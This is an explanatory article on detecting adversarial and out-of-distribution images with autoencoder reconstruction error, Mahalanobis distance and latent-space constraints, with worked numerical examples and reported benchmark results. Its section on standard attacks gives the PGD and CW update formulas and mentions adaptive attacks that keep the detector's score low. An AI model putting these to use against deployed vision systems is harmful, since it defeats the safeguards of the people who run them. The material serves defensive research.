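# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution images by reconstruction error and latent-space penalties

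## What is a reconstruction-error detector, and how is it tested?

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier trained on ten kinds of object will label a photograph of a face as one of the ten, often with high confidence. A small, deliberate change to a familiar picture can also produce a wrong label. Engineers therefore sometimes add a detector, a program that scores how unusual each incoming image is and flags those that score too high.

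A reconstruction-error detector compresses an image, rebuilds it from the compressed form, and uses the distance between the rebuilt image and the original as its score. Its designers train it only on in-distribution images and expect it to rebuild those well and all others badly.

### The autoencoder and its score

The standard tool for this is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder e turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code z = e(x), and the decoder d turns the code back into an image of the original size. The narrow layer between them is the bottleneck. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the code might have a hundred, so the networks can't just copy the picture and have to use what the training images have in common. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder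 Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* that if the bottleneck is as wide as the image, the network could learn to copy any input, which would make it useless as a detector.

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce a loss, commonly the mean squared error over the N training images:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ))‖²

After training, the same distance serves as the score of a new image:

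E(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖

The double bars stand for a norm, which combines the pixel differences into one number. The usual choice is the Euclidean (L2) norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

The designer can set the detector's threshold without having seen any anomalies. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), an early defence of this type, holds back some normal images from training and sets the threshold as low as possible while keeping false alarms on those images within the rate the application can tolerate. Much of the method's appeal is that neither training the autoencoder nor setting the threshold requires examples of attacks, since a detector trained on one attack may fail on the next. However, the designer controls only the false-alarm rate, and the proportion of anomalies missed varies with the kind of anomaly.

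### Ten invented scores

Suppose the designer accepts 5% false alarms and has twenty normal images for setting the threshold. Nineteen of them have errors of 0.30 or less, and one has an error of 0.41. The threshold goes to 0.30. Then ten new images arrive:

| Images | Reconstruction errors |
|---|---|
| Six normal | 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.36 |
| Four anomalous | 0.22, 0.33, 0.45, 0.60 |

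The detector flags everything above 0.30. It catches three anomalies, misses the one at 0.22 and raises one false alarm, at 0.36.

Those counts apply to one threshold, whereas the most common summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all thresholds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous image has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with half credit for a tie. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The anomalies at 0.60 and 0.45 each score higher than all six normal images, the one at 0.33 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.22 scores higher than four. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to rank the anomalies as more normal than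 the normal images.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the top anomaly had an error of 60 instead of 0.60, AUROC would stay at 87.5%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticize this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. A detector can have a perfect AUROC whether the gap between the two groups' scores is wide or tiny, but only a detector with a wide gap tolerates a badly chosen threshold.

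AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged images that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. When the images are ranked from highest score to lowest, the four anomalies are in places 1, 2, 4 and 6. Precision at those places is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which averages 85.4%.

That figure means little without knowing what share of the test images are anomalous. A random detector's AUPR equals the share of positives (*Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, 2019), so guessing would score 40% here and about 17% in the experiments of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which use one anomalous image for every five normal ones. AUPR also changes when the normal images become the positive class (to 93.1% in the example), which is why the early and influential paper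 *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) specifies which class is positive.

FPR95 is the measure most likely to mislead, because the name refers to two different quantities. In *Outlier Exposure*, the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of normal images wrongly flagged. With only four anomalies, the threshold must catch all four, so it has to be just below 0.22. Two of the six normal images lie above it, so FPR95 is 33%. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a classifier-based detector named ODIN, the threshold accepts 95% of the normal images, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted as normal. Accepting all six normal images puts the threshold at 0.36. The anomalies at 0.22 and 0.33 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 50%.

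Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat anomalies as the positive class, others treat normal images as positive, and some never define it. Even a paper that defines the positive class may not use the same definition for every metric. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats anomalies as positive for AUROC but measures FPR95 at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

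How much this matters becomes clear when a single score changes. Let the normal image at 0.36 score 0.70 instead, above every anomaly:

| Measure | Original scores | One normal image moved to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| AUPR, anomalies positive | 85.4% | 64.6% |
| AUPR, normal images positive | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| FPR95, 95% of anomalies caught | 33% | 33% |
| FPR95, 95% of normal images accepted | 50% | 100% |

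One version of FPR95 does not move, and the other reaches its worst possible value. (With ten images the jumps are of course cruder than in a real test.)

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss many anomalous images at a fixed threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a classifier of small object photographs and set one threshold that gave 5% false alarms. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 89.9%, but the detector missed 50.9% of them. It missed only 4.3% of another set of object photographs. They recommend using a single threshold for all the anomalous datasets and choosing it without any of those datasets, because people who deploy a detector don't know what images it will receive.

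### Unfamiliar images and manipulated ones

So far "anomaly" has covered two different things. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different source than the training data, which is called the in-distribution. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD broadly, including unseen classes, known objects with unusual features (a vehicle with a large bullbar) and changes of lighting or weather. Experiments on images mostly use a cruder definition, in which OOD images are those from another dataset. When that dataset closely resembles the training data, researchers call its images near-OOD.

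An attacker makes an adversarial example by adding a change δ to a familiar image x. The change is small enough to escape notice but makes the classifier f give a different label, so f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). A norm measures the size of δ. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Most researchers have worked on detecting either adversarial images or out-of-distribution images. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, survey the minority who treat the two problems together, and argue that a single defence would be simpler to build, secure and maintain than two. That is a good reason to want one detector, but the argument that one score can detect both kinds of image is a separate one, based on geometry.

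An image made of 3,072 numbers is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, where almost every point looks like television static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images occupy a thin, curved region of far lower dimension, called the data manifold, and the images of one dataset would occupy their own part of it. An autoencoder trained on those images learns roughly where that part lies, and its reconstructions fall on or near it, so the reconstruction error approximates an image's distance from the manifold. A face lies some way off the manifold of object photographs, while an adversarial example lies only just off it, because the attacker has moved a normal image a short way in a direction in which natural images do not vary. Both should therefore have a higher reconstruction error than normal images.

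This hypothesis assumes that anomalies lie off the manifold and that the autoencoder reconstructs off-manifold inputs poorly. Either assumption can fail independently of the other.

Meng and Chen come close to assuming the first part, since they define an adversarial example as one outside the set of naturally occurring images. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, cite experiments that found adversarial examples off the manifold, but they acknowledge that an attacker can deliberately make some that lie on it, and they leave those out of their tests. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives a counterexample to the second part. An all-black image consists of zeros, and an autoencoder without additive constants in its layers turns zeros into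 zeros, so it reconstructs the image perfectly even if the training data contains nothing like it.

### Two standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack at the centre of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, caps the change to each pixel value at a limit ε. At each step the attacker computes how the classifier's loss responds to every pixel value, moves each value a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original:

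xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here Π denotes the pulling back, and ε is the strength setting. Osada and colleagues use 2/256 and 8/256, or about two and eight levels on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The weaker setting cut a classifier's accuracy on small photographs of objects from 96% to under 6%. The number of iterations also matters. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a strong attack can take up to thousands of them.

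The CW attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sets no such cap and searches for the smallest total change that works. In its common L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max( Z_true − Z_wrong, −κ )

where Z_true is the classifier's raw output for the correct label, Z_wrong is the highest raw output for any other label, and the attacker tunes c to balance the two terms. The setting κ, or "confidence", is the lead that the wrong label must gain before the attacker stops pushing. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses the classifier's boundary. At κ = 10 it goes well past it, usually at the cost of a larger change. The two strength scales do not convert into each other, since ε limits the change to the image and κ sets a target for the classifier's output.

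Faint attacks are hard for a reconstruction-error detector to catch because they barely raise an image's score. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an autoencoder copies normal 32 × 32 colour images with a typical error of 0.05 per value. Their score is then 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.77. Suppose PGD then changes every value by the full 2/256 and the autoencoder removes the whole change, which is the best case for the detector. If the change is unrelated to the autoencoder's ordinary errors, the score rises only to about 2.80. At 8/256 it rises to about 3.27. The increase has to stand out against the natural spread of scores among normal images, so a blurry autoencoder may make the attack undetectable.

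Both attacks, as described, target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for changes that keep E(x) low. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

### The datasets

A handful of public image collections recur in nearly all the experiments:

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 0 to 9 | 28 × 28, greyscale |
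| CIFAR-10 | Ten classes of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | A hundred other classes in the same style | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | House numbers cropped from street photographs | 32 × 32, colour |
| TinyImageNet | 200 classes of animals, objects and scenes | 64 × 64, colour |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 178 × 218 in the aligned version, colour |
| LSUN | Scenes such as bedrooms, living rooms and towers | Larger and varied, colour |

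An experiment pairs one dataset as the in-distribution set with another as the OOD set. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the usual near-OOD test. CIFAR-10 against SVHN looks easier, because CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles while SVHN shows house numbers. A network with a fixed input size needs both sets at that size, so Osada and colleagues crop CelebA faces to 148 × 148 and rescale them to match the training images. Shrinking an image changes its texture, so a detector may partly be picking up the processing rather than the content.

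### Where a latent-space penalty can enter

E(x) compares an image with its reconstruction and does not use the code between them. An unusual image may well have an unusual code, even when the decoder rebuilds it accurately. A latent-space penalty is any term or shift that uses the code to raise the scores of such images. Researchers have put it in three places.

The simplest is the detection score itself. Denouden and colleagues leave the autoencoder's training alone and add a second term to its error:

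score(x) = α · M(e(x)) + β · E(x)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the average training code relative to the spread of the codes in each direction. The weights α and β put the two terms on a common scale, and the designer can compute them from normal images.

A penalty in the training loss acts earlier, so the network must be trained with it. Zhou adds a term that forces the codes of normal images into a small, known region while the network still has to reconstruct its training data. If those codes fill the region tightly enough, a code outside it can be used to flag an image as abnormal, even when the network reconstructs that image well.

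The remaining option is to change the code itself, between encoding and decoding. Osada and colleagues shift each code by an amount that grows with how atypical its length (norm) is, then decode it. A typical code hardly moves, so the copy of a normal image stays close to the original, while an atypical code moves further and produces a worse copy. Their network is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image. Their score, the penalized reconstruction error (PRE), is the distance between the image and what the flow rebuilds from the shifted code.

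## Why does reconstruction error miss some unfamiliar images, and does latent distance catch them?

An autoencoder's training loss measures only its errors on the training images. The loss doesn't penalize the network for reconstructing other images well, so it may happen to reconstruct some unfamiliar images with low error too. The smallest network with this problem takes "images" of two numbers each, which are points in a plane, and encodes each one as a single number.

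### A point far along the line

Let the encoder map a point (x, y) to the code z = 0.6x + 0.8y, and let the decoder map z back to (0.6z, 0.8z). Every reconstruction then lies on one line, and the reconstruction error is the point's distance from that line. Suppose the training set consists of four points:

(−1.28, −1.54), (−0.52, −0.86), (0.68, 0.74), (1.12, 1.66)

Each lies 0.1 from the line, and their codes are −2, −1, 1 and 2. No other linear autoencoder with a one-number code has a lower squared error on them.

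The point (6, 8) is eight units from the nearest training point, but it lies exactly on the line. Its code is 10 and the decoder returns (6, 8), so the error is zero, lower than for any training point. Any error threshold that flags (6, 8) also flags all the training data.

The code gives it away, because 10 is far outside the range from −2 to 2. Mahalanobis distance turns this into a number:

M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

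Here μ is the mean of the training codes and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much the codes vary in each direction. With a one-number code, M is the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. In this example, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so (6, 8) has a distance of 6.32.

| Point | Code | Reconstruction | Error E | Mahalanobis distance M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
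| The four training points | −2, −1, 1, 2 | Close by, on the line | 0.10 | 0.63 or 1.26 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | (6, 8) | 0 | 6.32 |
| (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |

The last row shows why a designer would also keep the reconstruction error. The point (−1.6, 1.2) lies off the line, but its code is exactly average, so latent distance alone would miss it. Even the plain sum M + E separates both anomalies from the training points, whose sums are at most 1.36.

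Mahalanobis distance works here because the normal codes form a single clump. If they formed two clumps, around −5 and 5, the point (0, 0) would be five units from either one, but its reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance would both be zero, so it would look more normal than the normal points.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this holds for linear autoencoders of any size, not just in two dimensions. The possible reconstructions fill a flat subspace with as many dimensions as the code has numbers, and the network reconstructs every point in that subspace perfectly. Because the subspace has no edges, it contains points arbitrarily far from the training data.

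### Nonlinear networks have blind spots too

Most image autoencoders use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network can behave like a linear one there. They trained a small ReLU autoencoder with a one-number code on 100 points from a single round cloud. They found a region well outside the cloud where reconstruction was almost perfect, with lower error than in much of the cloud itself.

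Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way. But when the training data formed two clouds, a sigmoid network had a strip of low reconstruction error running between them.

The same researchers then looked for unfamiliar images that an autoencoder reconstructs well. They used a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code, trained on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Because the code is so short, they could search it on a grid, decoding each point, passing the resulting image through the network again, and measuring how much it changed. One point outside the area of the training codes decoded to a shape that was none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, produced a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with a lowest training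 error of 1.61.

A latent distance would probably catch the first shape, whose code lies away from the others. It might well miss the blend, whose code lies on the border between the two classes. Bouman and Heskes warn that distance or density in the code does not always work.

The researchers built these images to be missed, so the images prove that blind spots exist but are little evidence of how often a real picture falls into one. One suspicious region contained slanted 1s, which a detector should accept. Whether the blind spots were easy to find depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and some disappeared in one pass through the training data and came back in the next. A designer can't tell from normal images alone which kind of network they have trained.

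Reconstruction error can also miss ordinary images. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. The average AUROC was 67.7%. With 9 held out it was 53.7%, which is close to guessing. With 1 held out it was 13.1%, so the network usually rebuilt a 1 better than the digits it had trained on.

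Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns to rebuild parts but not whether the parts belong together. Most digits contain strokes that could serve for a 1, and a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. To test this explanation, they trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and showed it digits with the top or bottom half blanked out. The AUROC was 52.3% for these images and 76.1% for images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another.

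### The effect of bottleneck size

A shorter code seems the obvious remedy, since it leaves the network less room to rebuild things it has never seen. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) reports that networks trained on MNIST reconstruct unfamiliar images as MNIST-like digits when the code is short, which produces a large error. If the code is long enough, the reconstructions look like other characters that are not in MNIST.

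However, a very short code also rebuilds normal images badly, so their errors overlap with those of unfamiliar images. When Yoon and colleagues left the digit 9 out of training and varied the code length, the AUROC was 62.6% with two numbers, peaked at 82.5% with eight, and fell to 50.6% with 64. A designer would need examples of 9 to find that peak, but designers choose this kind of detector because they have no examples of the anomaly. A short code can also leave blind spots, such as those Bouman and Heskes found with a code of two numbers.

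### The advantage of simple, smooth images

On photographs there is a more basic problem, which is that some pictures are easier to rebuild than others whatever the network has seen.

Suppose a decoder is so blurry that it preserves only the average of each small block of pixels. A block of fur with brightness values 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 comes back as 0.45 throughout, with an error of 0.41. A block of painted wall with values 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52 comes back as 0.51 throughout, with an error of 0.02. If the normal images are of animals and the anomalies are house numbers on plain walls, this detector ranks the animals as more anomalous than the house numbers, even if it was trained on a million animals.

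*AEROBLADE* (2024), which detects AI-generated images by their reconstruction error, reports that autoencoders reconstruct monochrome areas more accurately than complex ones. In real photographs, the error rises with the complexity of the patch.

Yoon and colleagues measured the consequences on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 (a large and varied collection shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels). The table gives AUROC for an ordinary autoencoder and for their own alternative, the normalized autoencoder:

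| Anomalous images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, normalized | ImageNet32, ordinary | ImageNet32, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.6% | 96.3% | 0.5% | 96.6% |
| SVHN house numbers | 17.5% | 92.0% | 10.2% | 98.5% |
| CelebA faces | 65.5% | 88.7% | 32.5% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 65.0% | 81.9% | 91.5% | 99.4% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary autoencoder is perfect on noise and almost perfectly wrong on plain grey. Its ranking of house numbers is reversed too.

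*Neural Image Compression* (2023) offers part of an explanation. Natural images consist mostly of low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the picture, and autoencoders tend to have low errors where the training data is dense. Smooth pictures therefore tend to have low errors, even when they are unfamiliar. The paper derives the link between error and density from the weak condition that the autoencoder does better on its training data than on images picked uniformly from all possible ones. Almost all of those look like static, so a network can meet the condition, and catch noise every time, without being able to tell one kind of photograph from another.

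Swapping the two datasets turns the failure into a success, as expected if smoothness drives the score. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports results for a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on SVHN. A VAE encodes each image as a distribution over codes instead of a single point. The model's likelihood score, which combines the reconstruction with a term for the code, gave an AUROC of 98.2% on CIFAR-10 but 21.3% on images of one constant colour, which are even smoother than house numbers.

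*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) shows the same asymmetry in plain reconstruction error. A VAE trained on MNIST separated the digits from KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters, but after training on KMNIST the errors of the two sets overlapped. The pattern was weaker for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN after training on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about house numbers. For this reason, Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, tests every pair in both directions, and found that many established scores did well in one direction and much worse in the other.

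The normalized autoencoder's figures show that reconstruction error doesn't have to behave like this. The network and the score are of the same kind as in the ordinary autoencoder, and only the training differs. Yoon and colleagues turn the squared error ℓ(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the sum of the numerator over all possible images, so the densities add up to one. Raising the density of the training images therefore requires lowering it elsewhere. Each training step reduces the error on normal images and increases it on "negative samples", images that the network currently rebuilds well. The search for negative samples starts from the decoder's outputs, where Bouman and Heskes also found the blind spots.

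Scoring an image takes no longer than before, but training is slow because each step involves dozens of search moves. For both sets of photographs, the researchers used MNIST digits as sample anomalies to choose the settings of all the models they compared.

### Adding Mahalanobis distance to the score

Denouden and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to the score after finding that an autoencoder trained only on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than it did about half of the test zeros. They suspected that those other digits, like the point (6, 8), lie near the surface of possible reconstructions but far from the part of it that normal images occupy.

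They trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit, treating the other nine digits as anomalies, and repeated this for ten bottleneck sizes from 2 to 798 numbers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the largest bottleneck doesn't compress it. Their score is α · M + β · E, where α is one divided by the standard deviation of M on held-out normal images, and β is the same for E.

The combined score raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits at the bottleneck size where reconstruction error worked best. For digit 3, AUROC rose from 86.1% to 91.2%. The gains were much larger at sizes where reconstruction error did badly. For digit 2 with a 64-number code, for example, AUROC rose from 69.6% to 93.7%.

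The combined score sometimes did worse than reconstruction error alone. For digit 5 with a code of two numbers, AUROC fell from 92.0% to 80.2%. That comparison somewhat favors reconstruction error, since two numbers was its best code size for this digit and the combined score did better with larger codes. At 32 numbers the combined score reached 94.4%, higher than reconstruction error reached at any size.

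Averaging the paper's results over the ten digits gives a clearer picture than any single digit:

| Numbers in the code | Mean AUROC, error alone | Mean AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| 32 | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 81.4% | 92.6% |
| 798 | 79.9% | 78.3% |

Reconstruction error becomes a worse detector as the code grows, and Mahalanobis distance compensates for this over a wide middle range. This may be most useful to a designer who can't search for the best bottleneck size, who could pick any size from about 8 to 128 and still do better on average than the 91.7% that reconstruction error averaged at its best size for each digit.

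The benefit disappears at the largest sizes, probably because the covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate. For a latent vector of 798 numbers, the matrix has over 300,000 distinct entries, and each autoencoder had only about 5,000 training images to estimate them from. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, still lists sensitivity to the covariance estimate as a main limitation of Mahalanobis distance, along with the assumption that normal data forms a roughly elliptical cloud.

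Denouden and colleagues do not say which class is positive in FPR95, but their numbers fit a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. On that reading, with digit 2 as the normal class and 64 latent numbers, reconstruction error flags every normal image and the combined score flags 27.7%. Reconstruction error can have an FPR95 of 100% and still reach an AUROC of 69.6% if the network rebuilds a small group of anomalies better than any normal image. The 1s are the most likely group, since they make up more than a tenth of the anomalies and are very easy to rebuild.

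The AUPR columns look mislabelled. The column that is supposed to treat anomalies as positive has values of about 5% in tests where about 90% of the images are anomalies. Random guessing would score about 90% in those tests.

The experiment also suits Mahalanobis distance unusually well because images of one handwritten digit come about as close to forming a single cluster as image data does. The researchers left natural images and detectors with several normal classes to future work.

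### Nearest neighbours and the KL term

Mahalanobis distance summarises all the normal codes with one centre and one ellipse. Nearest-neighbour distance instead measures how far a new code is from the closest training codes. In the example with two clumps, the point (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero but a nearest-neighbour distance of about five.

The detector has to keep the training codes and search them for every new image, and Denouden and colleagues rejected the method as too resource-intensive for many applications. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a code of 100 numbers for each, it stores five million numbers, while Mahalanobis distance needs about ten thousand.

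A VAE supplies a third distance almost for free. Its encoder gives each of the code's numbers a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and its training loss includes a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for straying from a standard Gaussian distribution called the prior:

KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² )

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and it grows as the code moves away from the origin. Using it as a score requires no stored data.

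| Latent distance | What it assumes about normal codes | What it needs when scoring | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One roughly elliptical clump | A mean and a covariance matrix | Codes in gaps between clumps |
| Nearest neighbour | Normal codes lie near one another, in any shape | All the training codes | Codes right beside normal ones |
| KL term of a VAE | They follow the prior | The encoder alone | Codes that land close to the prior |

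The last entry is a serious weakness. Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019) point out in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* that training pulls the code of every training image towards the prior, so an encoder trained only to do this will probably do the same with unfamiliar images.

On photographs, the KL term alone gave an AUROC between 25% and 29% when CIFAR-10 was the training set and SVHN supplied the anomalies. The exact figure depended on the noise model, which is the VAE's assumption about how pixel values scatter around the decoder's output. The SVHN house numbers therefore usually had codes closer to the prior than the normal CIFAR-10 images did. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, AUROC was 74% or 87%, again depending on the noise model.

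On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both scores reverse the ranking, so adding them together does not correct the reconstruction error. Yoon and colleagues also tested VAEs on this pair and got 19.1% from the reconstruction error and 18.5% from the likelihood, which includes the KL term. The KL term differs from Mahalanobis distance, so these results don't rule out that Mahalanobis distance would do better on photographs. But they do show that an unfamiliar photograph need not have a distant code.

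The KL term and the likelihood of a VAE can also give conflicting results, which depend heavily on the noise model. Csiszárik and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits. With a Gaussian noise model, they got an AUROC of 26% from the KL term and 98% from the likelihood. With a Bernoulli noise model, which treats pixels as if they were either black or white, the figures were 61% and 46%. A published result for "a VAE" on a pair of datasets is therefore of little use unless the paper reports the noise model and which term was used.

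Glazunov found that in VAEs whose codes had to stay within a limited region, the codes of unfamiliar images mostly landed in "holes", empty patches between the normal codes. Adversarial examples behaved similarly. Distance from the centre can't detect images whose codes fall in a hole near the middle of the region, but nearest-neighbour distance could if the hole is large compared with the usual gaps between normal codes.

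### Scores that are too low

Reversed rankings can still help detect unfamiliar images. An AUROC of 0.6% on plain grey images means that their reconstruction errors are lower than those of nearly all normal images. A threshold that flags only high errors misses them, but a detector could also flag errors that are unusually low.

Codes can be unusual in the same way. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a high-dimensional standard Gaussian. Its density is highest at the origin, but hardly any samples lie there because there is far more volume farther out. In 100 dimensions, nearly all samples have a length close to √100 = 10. A code of length 2 would be very atypical, but its short length would lower both the KL term and the Mahalanobis distance, making it look normal.

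Their method therefore measures how common a score is among normal images, regardless of whether it is high or low. For a VAE, it takes five quantities, including the KL term and the reconstruction term, estimates how each is distributed over the training data, and flags images with rare values. With Fashion-MNIST as the training set and MNIST as the anomalies, the method reached an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 93.1% for the likelihood.

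For photographs, Morningstar and colleagues used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow can rebuild any image exactly from its unaltered code, leaving no reconstruction error to measure, so they used the likelihood and its two components, one of which depends on the length of the code. Using all three raised AUROC from 6.4% for the likelihood alone to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 40.4% to 86.1% with faces as the normal images and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. These results are good evidence for two-sided scores, but they don't show that an autoencoder's error and code would do as well on the same photographs.

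The gain was small when the two datasets had similar textures. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC rose only from 52.0% to 56.9%. The researchers also turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, which changes what they show but not how smooth they are, and the method scored 53.3%.

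## Does constraining the latent code during training help?

An alternative to adding a term to the score is to train the model so that every code the encoder can produce decodes to a familiar image. An unfamiliar input must then have a large reconstruction error, because the output will still be a familiar image. In experiments that isolate such a constraint, it usually adds less than three points of AUROC. The same papers report larger gains, mostly from other changes, such as scoring the code as well as the image, comparing features instead of pixels, or using class labels.

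### Keeping codes within bounds

A constraint has to raise the reconstruction error of out-of-distribution points without raising that of the training points. The small autoencoder that encodes points in a plane rebuilt (6, 8) perfectly, although the training codes only ran from −2 to 2. If the encoder cuts codes off at −2 and 2, the code of (6, 8) drops from 10 to 2, the decoder returns (1.2, 1.6), and the error rises from 0 to 8. The errors of the training points stay at 0.1.

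The point (0, 0) still goes undetected, because its code of 0 is within the bounds but in the gap between the training codes −1 and 1. To detect such points, the normal codes must also fill the permitted region, or the decoder must turn codes in the gaps into normal points. The bounds can also be too tight. If they are −1 and 1, the decoder turns the training point (1.12, 1.66) into (0.6, 0.8), which raises the error of this normal point from 0.1 to 1.0.

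Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, used an autoencoder trained only on the digit 8 and moved step by step from the code of one 8 to the code of another. Some of the codes in between decoded to something like a 1. The autoencoder can map an actual 1 to those codes and reconstruct it almost unchanged.

Their network limits each number in the code to between −1 and 1, then uses two discriminators to fill the resulting cube with codes for normal images. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell two sources apart while another network learns to make them indistinguishable. The first discriminator compares the codes of normal images with points drawn evenly from the cube, so the encoder learns to spread its codes over the whole cube. The second compares real images with images decoded from random points in the cube, so the decoder learns to produce a plausible 8 from any of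 these points.

Random points cannot cover a cube with many dimensions, and a network trained on 9s still turned some codes into a shape like a 0. Perera and colleagues therefore search for codes that produce poor images. They train a classifier to recognise such images, move each random code in the direction that worsens the classifier's rating of its decoded image, and train the decoder to produce normal images from the moved codes too.

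Researchers usually test these methods by training a network on one class of a dataset, treating the other classes as anomalies, and averaging the results over the classes. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2020) reports an AUROC for *OCGAN* of 97.5% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10. An unconstrained autoencoder scored 59.0% on CIFAR-10, but it was a different network, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

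### Making codes predictable

A VAE constrains its codes with a fixed prior. Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, let the network learn the distribution of the codes instead. An extra network h predicts each number in the code from the numbers before it, and multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole code:

h(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) · …

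The training loss combines this with the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − d(e(x))‖² − λ log h(e(x))

The encoder limits each number in the code to between 0 and 1, and h divides that range into 100 bins. If h gives every bin the same probability, the number adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss. If h gives the correct bin a probability of one half, the number adds about 0.7. Since the encoder and h train together, the encoder can lower the loss by producing codes that are easier to predict. Abati and colleagues expect such codes to keep only what is common among normal images.

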